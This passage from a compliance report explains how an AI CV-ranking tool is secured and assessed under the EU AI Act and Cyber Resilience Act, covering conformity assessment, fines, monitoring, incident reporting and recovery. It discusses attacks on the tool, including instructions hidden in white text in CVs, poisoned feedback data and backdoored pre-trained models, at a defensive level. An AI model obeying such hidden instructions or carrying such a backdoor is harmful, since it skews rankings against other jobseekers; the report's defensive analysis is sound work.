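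The AI Act makes the provider responsible for accepting the remaining risk but doesn't specify who in the organisation should make that decision. Article 17 requires an accountability framework for management and staff, and the companion draft from CEN-CENELEC has a section on management responsibilities. The managing director is a sensible choice because they can pay for another measure or stop the sale, while the engineers who built the defences would be judging their own work.

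The companion draft also describes consulting others, including affected people, as useful when a provider sets its criteria and evaluates risks. The company could ask an organisation that represents jobseekers whether 5 lost interviews a year is acceptable. The company then has to assess the risk from hidden text together with the risks from poisoned feedback, tampered components and data leaks, because the overall risk must be acceptable too.

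### Which systems need an outside body

Before selling the tool, the company must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, this must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition, if the provider has applied the harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
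| The same biometric systems, if the standards are missing or the provider has applied them only in part | A notified body |
| All other uses in Annex III, including recruitment, exams and credit scoring | The provider |
| Products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, often a notified body |

Recruitment tools are in the third row, so the company carries out the assessment itself, whether or not a standard exists. Under Annex VI, it verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, by which it assumes responsibility for compliance. It also adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU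 database.

The missing cybersecurity standard matters more for the other groups. Without it, a provider of face recognition can't choose self-assessment. For products, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, clarified that a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid using a notified body by applying harmonised standards. But a manufacturer can do this only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the option is of little use until those exist.

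Under Annex VII, a notified body reviewing the provider's file can ask for further evidence or tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. This gives a provider of face recognition a reason to test against capable attackers from the start. No notified body examines the ranking tool before it is sold.

### Authorities and fines

After the sale, a national market surveillance authority can examine the tool even if no one has been harmed. Article 74 gives it full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data, where relevant and necessary for its task. It can also demand the source code if other tests and audits have not been enough and it needs the code to assess compliance. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the authority if they need them for their work.

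The authority would probably compare the limits with the dates of the tests, then ask who the simulated attackers were and what they knew. The company's logs could show whether recruiters open the original CVs as often as they did in the tests. If they don't, the result of 1 success in 600 is weak evidence of how secure the tool is in use.

The European AI Office, rather than the national authority, supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It would supervise a model developer that sold its own recruitment tool, but not the company in the example, which adapted someone else's model. The office can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies with certain orders.

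Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its duties, including the security requirements, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies and, since the Omnibus, to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. Supplying incorrect or misleading information to an authority carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

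If the company behind the ranking tool has a turnover of €8 million, the maximum fine for a security breach is €240,000. The measure against tampered components costs €200,000 a year, so the fine alone would hardly deter the company from leaving it out, especially if an inspection is unlikely. An order to withdraw the tool is a greater threat, because it could end most of the company's income.

### Self-assessment or fixed thresholds

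A company that sets its own limits, designs its own tests and accepts its own results has an incentive to protect too little, because it pays for the measures while applicants suffer most of the harm. It could, for example, test the tool on 600 CVs with tricks copied from old websites and truthfully report that none succeeded. Its file would look better than the one in the worked example, although the evidence would be much worse.

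A fixed threshold would prevent the company from choosing a lenient limit, but the same threshold would not suit every system. If the law allowed a success rate of 1% for every high-risk system, the ranking tool, with 500 attempts a year, would harm about 5 people a year. A recruitment tool with 20 attempts a year would harm about one person every five years. For surgical equipment, a 1% chance that an attack succeeds could be intolerable. Separate thresholds for each kind of system would fit better, but someone would have to write and update many of them.

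A threshold also needs a fixed set of attacks, because providers could otherwise pass by choosing weak ones. But a fixed set quickly becomes outdated. A rule based on the fixed list of attacks in the *AutoDojo* tests would have certified a filter as perfect even though newly generated attacks could still get past it.

These are good reasons not to fix a universal number, but they don't justify leaving the test design entirely to the provider. A standard could require every provider to report what its testers knew, how long they worked, how many independent attacks they tried and whether the developers had seen those attacks before. It could also require the upper bound alongside the success rate, and proof that the provider set its limits beforehand. Such rules would suit many kinds of system and wouldn't become outdated when a new attack appeared. They would fit naturally under the draft's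 headings on test design, attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria.

Reporting rules still work only if somebody reads the reports. The Act allows the Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to recruitment and the other uses in Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. The case for this extension would be strong if early inspections found many files reporting perfect results from tests against weak attackers.

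## Does meeting another law or standard count?

Much of the company's file could also serve other laws and certificates. Meeting one of those laws, the Cyber Resilience Act, can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only if the manufacturer shows that its product reaches the level of protection Article 15 demands. This route saves paperwork, but it generally isn't open to a tool that recruiters use only in a web browser. As of early December 2026, no certificate or technical standard appeared to have a similar effect. The draft cybersecurity standard will cover only part of what Article 15 requires on cybersecurity, even after the Official Journal cites it, so the company has to combine evidence from several sources.

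### When the Cyber Resilience Act counts

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Article 12 of the CRA, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024), covers products that are also high-risk AI systems. They count as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if:

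- the product meets the CRA's security requirements for products;
- the manufacturer's processes meet the CRA's requirements for handling vulnerabilities; and
- the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

Ordinary CRA compliance is not enough because of the condition about the declaration. A company that can show encrypted connections and prompt updates must still show that its ranking tool resists hidden text and poisoned feedback. Recital 51 of the CRA says the risk assessment for such a product should cover data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. The company would therefore need much the same tests and limits as before.

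Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, repeated this rule in the AI Act as Article 42(3). The adopted text on EUR-Lex refers back to the CRA's conditions, and according to recital 19 it is meant to make the rule more visible without changing how the two laws interact. The paragraph has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. It has little practical use yet, because the AI Act's requirements for the ranking tool start on 2 December 2027 and most of the CRA starts nine days later. It is unclear whether a CRA declaration would count during those nine days, so a company launching then should be ready to show compliance with Article 15 directly.

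Under both laws, such a system is "deemed" to comply, whereas a harmonised standard creates only a presumption. The difference may be small in practice, although "deemed" sounds harder to challenge. If an authority found that the tool followed hidden instructions, it could argue that the declaration had never demonstrated the required level of cybersecurity.

The rule also doesn't cover the accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15. In the earlier example, a model gives erratic scores to applications that switch between two languages. A CRA declaration could cover a coaching firm exploiting this flaw, but not bilingual applicants triggering it by accident. The company would still have to address the accidental case under the AI Act and meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight.

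The manufacturer normally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for both laws, so the ranking company could assess its own tool. Products that the CRA classes as important or critical are the exception. For example, the CRA classes network management software as important. If a provider sold such software as an AI safety component for critical digital infrastructure, the AI Act alone would allow self-assessment. But without harmonised standards under the CRA, a notified body would have to assess whether the software met the CRA's cybersecurity requirements.

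Those standards are also late. No CRA standard had appeared in the Official Journal by 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, updated on 16 November, reports that a general standard on cyber resilience had passed its formal vote, but that there were no plans to cite it in the Journal. The standards on technical security measures are due by 30 October 2027, six weeks before the CRA applies. Even a cited CRA standard would give a presumption of conformity only with the CRA's requirements, so the manufacturer would still have to demonstrate the level of cybersecurity required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

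### Which systems can use the CRA route

Whether the ranking tool falls under the CRA depends mainly on where its software runs. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, describes guidance on this that the Commission approved in July 2026. Under that guidance, software that users install and run on their own devices is a product under the CRA, but a web application they reach only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of such a product. The guidance isn't binding, but authorities are likely to follow it.

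Suppose the company offers a desktop program that displays the rankings, while the model runs on the company's servers. This remote processing is part of the product if the program needs it to perform one of its functions and the company developed the server software or had it developed under its responsibility. The adapted ranking model would probably meet this test, but a hosted model that another developer had built independently might not.

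The CRA also excludes some products. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) lists medical devices, motor vehicles, certified aviation products and marine equipment, which have their own laws. It also explains that the CRA does not cover products a manufacturer makes only for its own use. An employer that built a ranking tool for its own recruiters could therefore be a provider under the AI Act but be unable to use the CRA route.

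| High-risk system | Can a CRA declaration satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements? |
|---|---|
| Ranking tool used only in a browser | Generally no |
| Ranking program installed on recruiters' computers | Yes, if it meets the conditions |
| Ranking tool that an employer builds only for itself | No |
| AI in a medical device | No |
| AI in machinery | Article 15 no longer applies directly |

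Only the installed version qualifies, even though the browser version could use the same model and face the same dishonest applicants. Following the CRA voluntarily wouldn't help, because Article 42(3) covers only systems within the CRA's scope. Building a desktop program just to qualify wouldn't make sense either. The company would take on all the CRA's other duties, including handling vulnerabilities for a support period of usually at least five years, and would still have to prove that the tool meets Article 15.

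### Machinery and other regulated products

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so Article 15 does not apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those cited under the AI Act. The AI cybersecurity standard could therefore help them too, once the Official Journal has cited it.

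Machinery manufacturers may also have to comply with the CRA. The European Commission's FAQ gives the example of a machine that packs vegetables for supermarkets. Suppose an AI camera on that machine stops the blade when it detects a hand. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require the manufacturer to protect the control system against tampering. The CRA will cover the machine's connected software from December 2027, and the new AI requirements should cover attacks that fool the camera's model.

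According to the FAQ, meeting the CRA's cybersecurity requirements does not automatically satisfy those of the Machinery Regulation, or vice versa. That answer predates the Omnibus, so the Commission could still link the two when it writes the AI requirements for machinery. Recital 42 of the Omnibus, which describes those requirements, doesn't mention such a link.

For products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices, the Omnibus lets another law count in a different way. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product's own safety law already protects people at least as well as particular AI Act requirements, and may limit those requirements accordingly. The European Parliament and Council state that overall protection must not fall. This could eventually spare a manufacturer of surgical equipment some duplicate cybersecurity work, but it doesn't apply to Annex III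 uses such as recruitment.

### Certificates and voluntary standards

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a system certified under the EU's Cybersecurity Act is presumed to comply with the parts of Article 15 that its certificate covers, provided the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference. These certification schemes can cover services as well as products, so one could suit the browser version of the ranking tool.

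No scheme for AI systems appears to exist yet. The first EU scheme, EUCC, is mainly for security products such as chips and smart cards, and was not designed around poisoned training data or hidden instructions. Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act* reports that in January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act with a default period of 12 months for developing a scheme. Even on that timetable, a scheme requested in December 2026 would be ready only as the duties for the ranking tool begin.

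The company can also follow ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard on the security of AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover five phases, from secure design to secure end of life, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. The end-of-life phase is easy to forget. When the company retires an old ranking model, for example, it should also delete copies on test servers, because a thief could use them to extract applicants' data or practise attacks.

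EN 304 223, a European standard on AI security, does not give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the Official Journal hasn't cited it for that purpose. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards, while EN 304 223 comes from another standards body, ETSI. ETSI's drafts for the CRA also have numbers beginning with 304, so they are easy to confuse with it.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security in an organisation. It covers, for example, who may access which data and how the organisation handles incidents. ENISA argued in 2023 that because AI is essentially software, such general standards can reduce some of the risks to it if there is guidance on applying them to AI. The CEN-CENELEC draft reflects a similar view, and an optional annex recommends including AI in the information security management system.

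An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would be useful evidence that the company manages its accounts, updates and backups properly. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so it should make sure to include the servers where it retrains the model. The certificate also concerns the company's security management rather than the tool itself, so a certified company can still sell a tool that obeys instructions hidden in white text. Like EN 304 223, ISO/IEC 27001 gives no presumption of conformity unless the Official Journal cites it for the AI Act.

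### What the draft cybersecurity standard leaves out

The CEN-CENELEC draft covers only AI-specific security. It says conventional requirements for servers, networks and ordinary software still apply but are outside its scope. Providers are supposed to use it with other harmonised standards for the AI Act and with established security practice. But the draft has no normative references, so it doesn't make any other standard compulsory. A company could therefore follow every clause and still run the tool on a server with a known security hole.

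The legal duty covers the whole system, so this company would have a presumption of conformity for one part and no evidence for the rest. The most important part of the final standard will be Annex ZA, which is meant to show how the standard's clauses correspond to the AI Act's requirements. The company should read that annex before deciding what evidence it still needs.

The border between AI-specific and conventional security can also leave some attacks uncovered. Most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in real CVs would also work on a simple keyword counter, so it isn't AI-specific under the test Nolte and colleagues proposed. Conventional security checks would probably miss it too, because the applicant uploads a harmless file through the proper form.

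The most common manipulation of the ranking tool could therefore be covered by neither set of standards. The draft's definition of model evasion is arguably broad enough to include it, since it covers any attack that alters an AI system's correct behaviour on a specific input. The company shouldn't depend on that reading, and should test for hidden keywords either way, because they change the ranking and harm other applicants.

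### What the provider has to combine

For the browser version, the company needs every item in this table except the last. For an installed version, it could use the same evidence to support a CRA declaration.

| Evidence | What it can show | Legal effect under Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specific tests that follow the draft standard | Resistance to poisoning, hidden instructions and data leaks | No presumption until the Official Journal cites the standard |
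| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers the relevant servers | Sound management of accounts, updates and backups | Supporting evidence |
| Security tests of the website, database and upload form | Resistance to ordinary break-ins | Supporting evidence |
| Tests of the whole tool | Whether hidden keywords, faulty text extraction or careless checks lead to wrong interviews | Supporting evidence |
| Written agreement with the model's supplier, where the Act requires one | What the supplier will disclose about the pre-trained model | Separate duty under Article 25; supporting evidence |
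| CRA declaration | That the installed version meets the CRA and the level required by Article 15 | Compliance with the cybersecurity requirements, if the conditions hold |

"Supporting evidence" is still valuable, because an authority would have more reason to trust a well-designed test of the whole tool than a certificate that excludes the model.

### What falls to the deployer

The provider has to build a tool that employers can use securely, but each employer controls its own staff, computers and accounts. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, employers must use the tool according to its instructions and give human oversight to competent people. For the ranking tool, the work could divide like this:

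| Weak point | Provider | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Builds in two-step logins and separate roles | Gives each recruiter their own account and closes it when they leave |
| Documents | Passes on only visible text | Uploads original files instead of pasting text |
| Wrong rankings | Displays the original CV and explains how to check it | Gives recruiters time to check |
| Connected systems | Asks only for the data the tool needs | Keeps the personnel database separate |
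| Installed software | Supplies security updates | Installs them |

Pasting removes the font colour and size that would reveal hidden text, so the provider's filter can't recognise white text from a CV. If recruiters are likely to paste text anyway, a warning in the instructions may not be enough. The provider has to consider foreseeable misuse, so it should probably disable pasting.

Some employers have further duties under the NIS2 Directive, which generally covers medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors. A large hospital group must secure its own networks and consider the security of its suppliers, so it may ask the ranking company for test results. A hotel chain usually has no such duty. In both cases, the provider remains responsible for the tool's design under Article 15, and a hospital's strong network security can't fix a model that ranks applicants by hidden text.

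NIS2 can also cover providers of cloud services, including software that customers use through a browser, but small companies are generally exempt. The ranking company has a turnover of €8 million, so NIS2 usually wouldn't apply to it if it had fewer than 50 employees. Neither the CRA nor NIS2 would then cover its browser version, and the main EU rules on the tool's security would be Article 15 and the GDPR.

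A deployer can also become the provider, for instance by putting its own name on the tool or substantially modifying it. If a recruitment agency sold the ranking tool under its own brand, the agency would take over responsibility for Article 15. The Omnibus specifies that the original company must then supply, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and ways the tool can fail, and targeted access for testing. This gives the original company another reason to keep its security file understandable to outsiders.

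### One set of evidence or several

A single file is cheaper, and the Omnibus encourages this approach by requiring the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together. That requirement covers the laws in Annex I, which doesn't include the CRA, so it doesn't oblige the Commission to request a joint standard for the AI Act and the CRA.

Security is a better reason than cost for keeping one file. Suppose the company's IT team rates a stolen recruiter login as a minor problem because recruiters can't change any settings. The AI team rates the extraction of training data as unlikely because an attacker would need a login, and the IT team is responsible for logins. Each team has relied on the other, so neither has assessed the risk that a thief could use a stolen login to find out who applied for jobs. With a single file, the company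 would be more likely to notice that an attacker could combine the two weaknesses.

The argument against relying on general product rules is that people may apply them as if AI were ordinary software. According to IBF Solutions, the new general CRA standards cover topics such as authentication, encryption, secure default settings, logging and updates. Access control and logging would help against data theft (threat D), and checks on updates might help against a tampered component (threat C). But the recruitment agency that poisons feedback (threat B) doesn't need to break in or steal a login, and an applicant who hides instructions (threat A) uses the upload form as intended.

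The CRA also requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. For ordinary software, this usually means patching them. No patch fully removes a language model's tendency to follow instructions in a document, so the company would have to show that its other measures prevent applicants from exploiting that tendency in practice. A team that only compares its software with a database of published flaws could miss this problem.

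Article 12 of the CRA resolves this objection in principle, because the declaration must demonstrate the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 of the AI Act requires. But nobody outside the ranking company has to check that claim before the sale. The company should keep one file and list the AI-specific attacks, tests and limits separately within it. If it could delete all those entries without having to change its CRA declaration, the declaration would not demonstrate what Article 15 requires.

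## When must the ranking and the defences be revised?

The company has to revise its ranking of risks whenever the facts behind it change, including facts about attackers. Under the AI Act, it must monitor the tool as long as it is in use, report serious incidents and, after some changes, repeat the conformity assessment. Attackers used AI much more in autumn 2026, mostly to exploit old weaknesses in ordinary software. This also makes attacks on the ranking model more likely, because an intruder who gets into a server can replace the model stored on it.

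### Monitoring after the sale

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle. For cybersecurity, "consistently" is ambiguous, because an unchanged system becomes less secure as attackers improve. It makes more sense to read the word as requiring protection that stays appropriate than as requiring the system to keep behaving as it did in testing, since Article 15(5) ties protection to the risks, which change. Under the second reading, a company could leave the system unchanged for years.

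*Article 72* of the AI Act requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether the system still complies. The effort should be proportionate to the risks. For the ranking tool, useful data would include the share of CVs with hidden text, the gap between recruiters' blind scores and the tool's scores, and how often recruiters open the original CV. The company depends on employers for some of this data, so it should agree with them in advance on what they will send.

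The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission was originally supposed to impose a template for it, but the amended Article 72 on EUR-Lex now requires guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for recruitment tools begin.

The start date of the monitoring and reporting duties is not entirely clear. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and these duties are in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 and August 2028 for incident reporting. The later dates are more convincing, because the rule that classifies a recruitment tool as high-risk is in a postponed section. The company should still start monitoring early, because it needs to know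 what a normal month looks like to recognise an unusual one.

### Which incidents the company must report

According to the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights. Of these, a recruitment tool is most likely to cause a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

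The Commission's draft guidance gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. Such an event is serious only if it leads to one of the listed harms. An applicant who gets ahead by using white text causes a misclassification, but probably doesn't cause a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. An altered model that lowers the scores of applicants over 50 probably does, because EU law prohibits age discrimination in recruitment. A leak of applications could also be a serious incident, since data protection is a fundamental right. Poisoned feedback that favours one agency's candidates is harder to classify. It is unfair, but it may be discriminatory only if those candidates differ from the others in, for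 example, age or sex.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider has at most 15 days to report, counted from the day it learns of the incident or, in some cases, from the day the deployer does. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A discriminatory ranking model used in several countries could fall under the two-day limit.

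The reporting deadline may run from when an employer learns of an incident, so the company should give recruiters a contact who answers the same day. The company may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September 2025, and Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft after the Omnibus. Until the guidance is final, a company that can't tell whether an incident is serious takes less risk by reporting it.

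### Which changes require a new assessment

A substantial modification is a change to a system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment.

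CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies this definition to a tool much like the one in the example. A retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then also uses the software for internal promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the original assessment had not anticipated these changes, they would probably be a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider and be responsible for the software's cybersecurity.

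CERRE finds smaller changes harder to classify, such as retraining on the latest twelve months of applications, lowering the score needed for the shortlist, or replacing the underlying language model with a newer version. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

The company therefore has good reason to plan its changes before the first assessment. It could state that it will retrain every month, that no agency will supply more than 50 applications, and that it will release a new version only if the results for a fixed set of applications stay within stated limits. A plan to use "any suitable language model" would be too broad, because the company cannot test models that do not yet exist. CERRE likewise says that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

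The plan should also cover security fixes. According to CERRE, the *Blue Guide*, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, lets a manufacturer treat software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. If the company had to wait for a new assessment before blocking a new way of hiding text, applicants could use it in the meantime. When a new assessment is necessary, the company doesn't have to repeat tests of parts the change did not affect.

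Many events call for a new look at the risks without requiring a new conformity assessment:

| Event | What the company checks again | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining | Rankings of a fixed set of applications; results for each agency | No, if planned and within the stated limits |
| New data source, such as performance reviews | Who could poison it; score differences between groups | Likely, if unplanned |
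| New version of the language model | The signature, then all layers together | Depends on the original plan |
| New permission, such as sending emails | What an attacker could make the model do | Likely, if unplanned |
| A large employer adopts the tool | Attackers' motives; number of people affected | Probably not, if the purpose stays the same |
| A researcher publishes an attack | Whether it works against the whole tool | No, though the fix might require one |
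| An incident or near miss | The estimate for that threat; how long detection took | No, though the fix might require one |
| Hidden text in close to 630 CVs a year | Whether the remaining risk is still within the limit | No |

The figure of 630 comes from the company's own file, where the company accepts the risk from hidden text only up to about that many attempts. Any assumption behind a decision to accept a risk can become a trigger for revision in this way.

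A supplier's change can matter even if the company changes nothing. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm. An update improves the estimates but shifts their distribution, and the unchanged alarm system starts to perform worse. Similarly, a supplier of text-extraction software could update its program to recover faint text from scanned documents, and the ranking model would then receive words that recruiters can't see.

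The company should review the ranking and the defences on a fixed schedule and whenever a trigger occurs, and it should name the person who watches for triggers. With a yearly review alone, it could take months to respond to an attack published the day after the last review. Triggers allow a faster response, but somebody has to notice them, and a slow change may never set one off.

### How attackers changed in 2026

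Most of the 2026 evidence concerns attacks that use AI as a tool, for instance to find a security flaw in a website. An attack on an AI system instead exploits that system's own weaknesses, as when a job applicant hides instructions in a CV.

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking software, originally designed for security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

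Three weeks earlier, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the agency's head had pointed to a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities, including more than a thousand that the Linux project had patched in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two reports are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI against old weaknesses that organisations had never fixed.

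AI models are also getting better at carrying out attacks without human help. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites controlled tests in which the UK AI Security Institute gave the most advanced models cybersecurity tasks. The estimated length of the tasks they could complete on their own had been doubling over months rather than years, and recent results suggested that the pace might be increasing.

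Results from controlled tests may not carry over to real networks, and only a few models currently have the strongest capabilities. But the European Commission expects these capabilities to become more accessible to criminals as open models improve.

The time to patch is also getting shorter. The European Commission warns that AI reduces the time attackers need to exploit a vulnerability, and that applying fixes is harder than releasing them. A company that installs updates monthly could stay exposed for weeks after a fix is released. AI also gives defenders more flaws to check and repair. Anthropic reported that its Mythos system had produced 23,019 candidate findings, according to eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* (2026).

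### How AI-assisted attacks affect the ranking tool

Cheaper attacks can raise the risks to the ranking tool even if the tool and its customers stay the same. In the earlier example, a coaching firm would have had to spend €20,000 to look for a trick that it expected to bring in €5,000, so it didn't look. If an AI agent can do the same search for €2,000, the attack becomes profitable with the original 50 customers.

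The effect differs between threats. Stealing a recruiter's login (threat D) is an ordinary attack, so the NCSC's evidence applies to it directly. Tampering with the pre-trained model (threat C) becomes easier if an attacker can break into the publisher's servers or the company's own with little effort. Hidden instructions (threat A) may become more effective, because an agent can test thousands of wordings on a private copy. Poisoned feedback (threat B) changes least, since it still requires a few hundred excellent candidates.

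The company shouldn't simply raise its estimates in proportion to the rise in AI-assisted attacks. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want. Someone who breaks into companies to extort money has little interest in who gets a job interview. More break-ins therefore create more opportunities to tamper with a ranking model, but the number of attempts may not rise as much.

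### Revising the estimate for the tampered component

Suppose the publisher of the company's pre-trained model announces that intruders had access to its servers for three weeks, and that it can't tell whether they altered any files. The valid signature on the company's copy doesn't rule out tampering, because the intruders may have changed the model before the publisher signed it.

The company should first check whether it downloaded its copy before the intrusion. If it did, the copy is unaffected and only later updates are suspect. If it downloaded the copy during those three weeks, it raises the yearly probability of threat C from 0.5% to 2%, the top of its original range. The expected number of people wrongly affected then rises from 0.5% × 50,000 = 250 to 2% × 50,000 = 1,000.

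The measure against C, which removes 60% of the risk, now spares 600 people a year instead of 150 and moves from last to first in the order of spending:

| Measure against | People spared per €1,000, before | After | Place in the order of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: tampered component | 0.75 | 3.0 | Last → first |
| B: poisoned feedback | 2.0 | 2.0 | First → second |
| A: hidden instructions | 1.5 | 1.5 | Second → third |
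| D: data leak | 1.25 | 1.25 | Third → last |

The measure against C ranks above the one against B once the probability exceeds about 1.3%. The company therefore only has to decide whether the true figure is higher than that, and doesn't need to establish that it is exactly 2%.

The revision's effect on what the company buys depends on its budget. With €250,000, the best combination is the measures against A, B and C both before and after the revision, so only the order of the work changes. With €200,000, the best choice changes from the measures against A, B and D to the measure against C alone. Before the revision, the measures against A, B and D together spared 170 people and the measure against C spared 150, but the measure against C now spares 600.

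The company also has to reconsider the other threats, because evidence that one estimate is too low may affect several. The publisher's announcement is a reason to revise the estimate for C. A wave of password thefts among the company's customers would be a reason to revise the probability of a data leak (D), and if the company raised it from 3% to more than 7.2%, the measure against D would come first.

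The revision matters even if the company has already bought the measure against C, because the remaining yearly probability is now 0.8% instead of 0.2%. To keep the chance of affecting 10,000 people or more within the 0.1% limit, blind review by recruiters would have to expose a tampered model within two months in 87.5% of cases, up from half.

If recruiters would recognise an error in 1% of the top-ranked applications, as assumed earlier, a sample of 207 would be just large enough to contain one such error with that probability. A single error is weak evidence, so the company might want to see three, which would take a sample of about 500 and 25 hours of recruiters' time. Replacing the suspect model might be better. The 60% is also in doubt if the measure relies on the publisher's own records.

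The file should contain the old estimate, the new one, the reason for the change and the date. The company should also lower an estimate when the evidence supports it, for instance after it rebuilds the tool on a copy from before the intrusion. If estimates only go up, they eventually stop helping the company choose between measures.

### From detection to recovery

The tool ranks about 137 applications a day, so every day of delay after an attack affects about that many people. If the company waited the full 15 days that Article 73 allows for a report before it stopped using a tampered model, the model would rank another 2,050 or so applications. The company therefore needs its own, much shorter limits. They might look like this:

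| Step | Time limit | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Two months after the attack begins | Compares recruiters' blind scores with the tool's rankings every two weeks |
| Isolation | Four hours after a credible alarm | Suspends retraining, blocks affected accounts and takes the model out of use |
| Preserving evidence | The same day | Copies the model, training data and logs to a separate system |
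| Rollback | Three days | Installs a clean version and tests it |
| Recovery | Two weeks | Ranks the affected applications again and contacts employers |

The company can isolate the model before it is certain that an alarm is real. While the model is out of use, recruiters have to read about 137 applications a day themselves. At three minutes each, that takes about seven hours in total, shared between all the employers. Even if only one alarm in ten is real, waiting a day exposes about 14 applicants on average to a corrupted ranking. Isolating the model within four hours is realistic only if someone is on duty at weekends and can switch the tool off without asking the managing director.

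The company should copy the evidence before the rollback. Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before investigating a serious incident in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The article doesn't mention emergency repairs, but overwriting the tampered model would destroy the same evidence. The company can send a short first report on the day of the alarm, keep an untouched copy and then restore the service. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

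Rolling back is difficult when a component has been tampered with, because every version of the ranking tool built on it may contain the same backdoor. The company needs a version built on a different, verified model, and adapting and testing one could take weeks. It should prepare this spare in advance, or accept that recruiters will rank by hand for longer than three days. If the company describes the spare and its tests in the original conformity assessment, switching to the spare should not count as a substantial modification.

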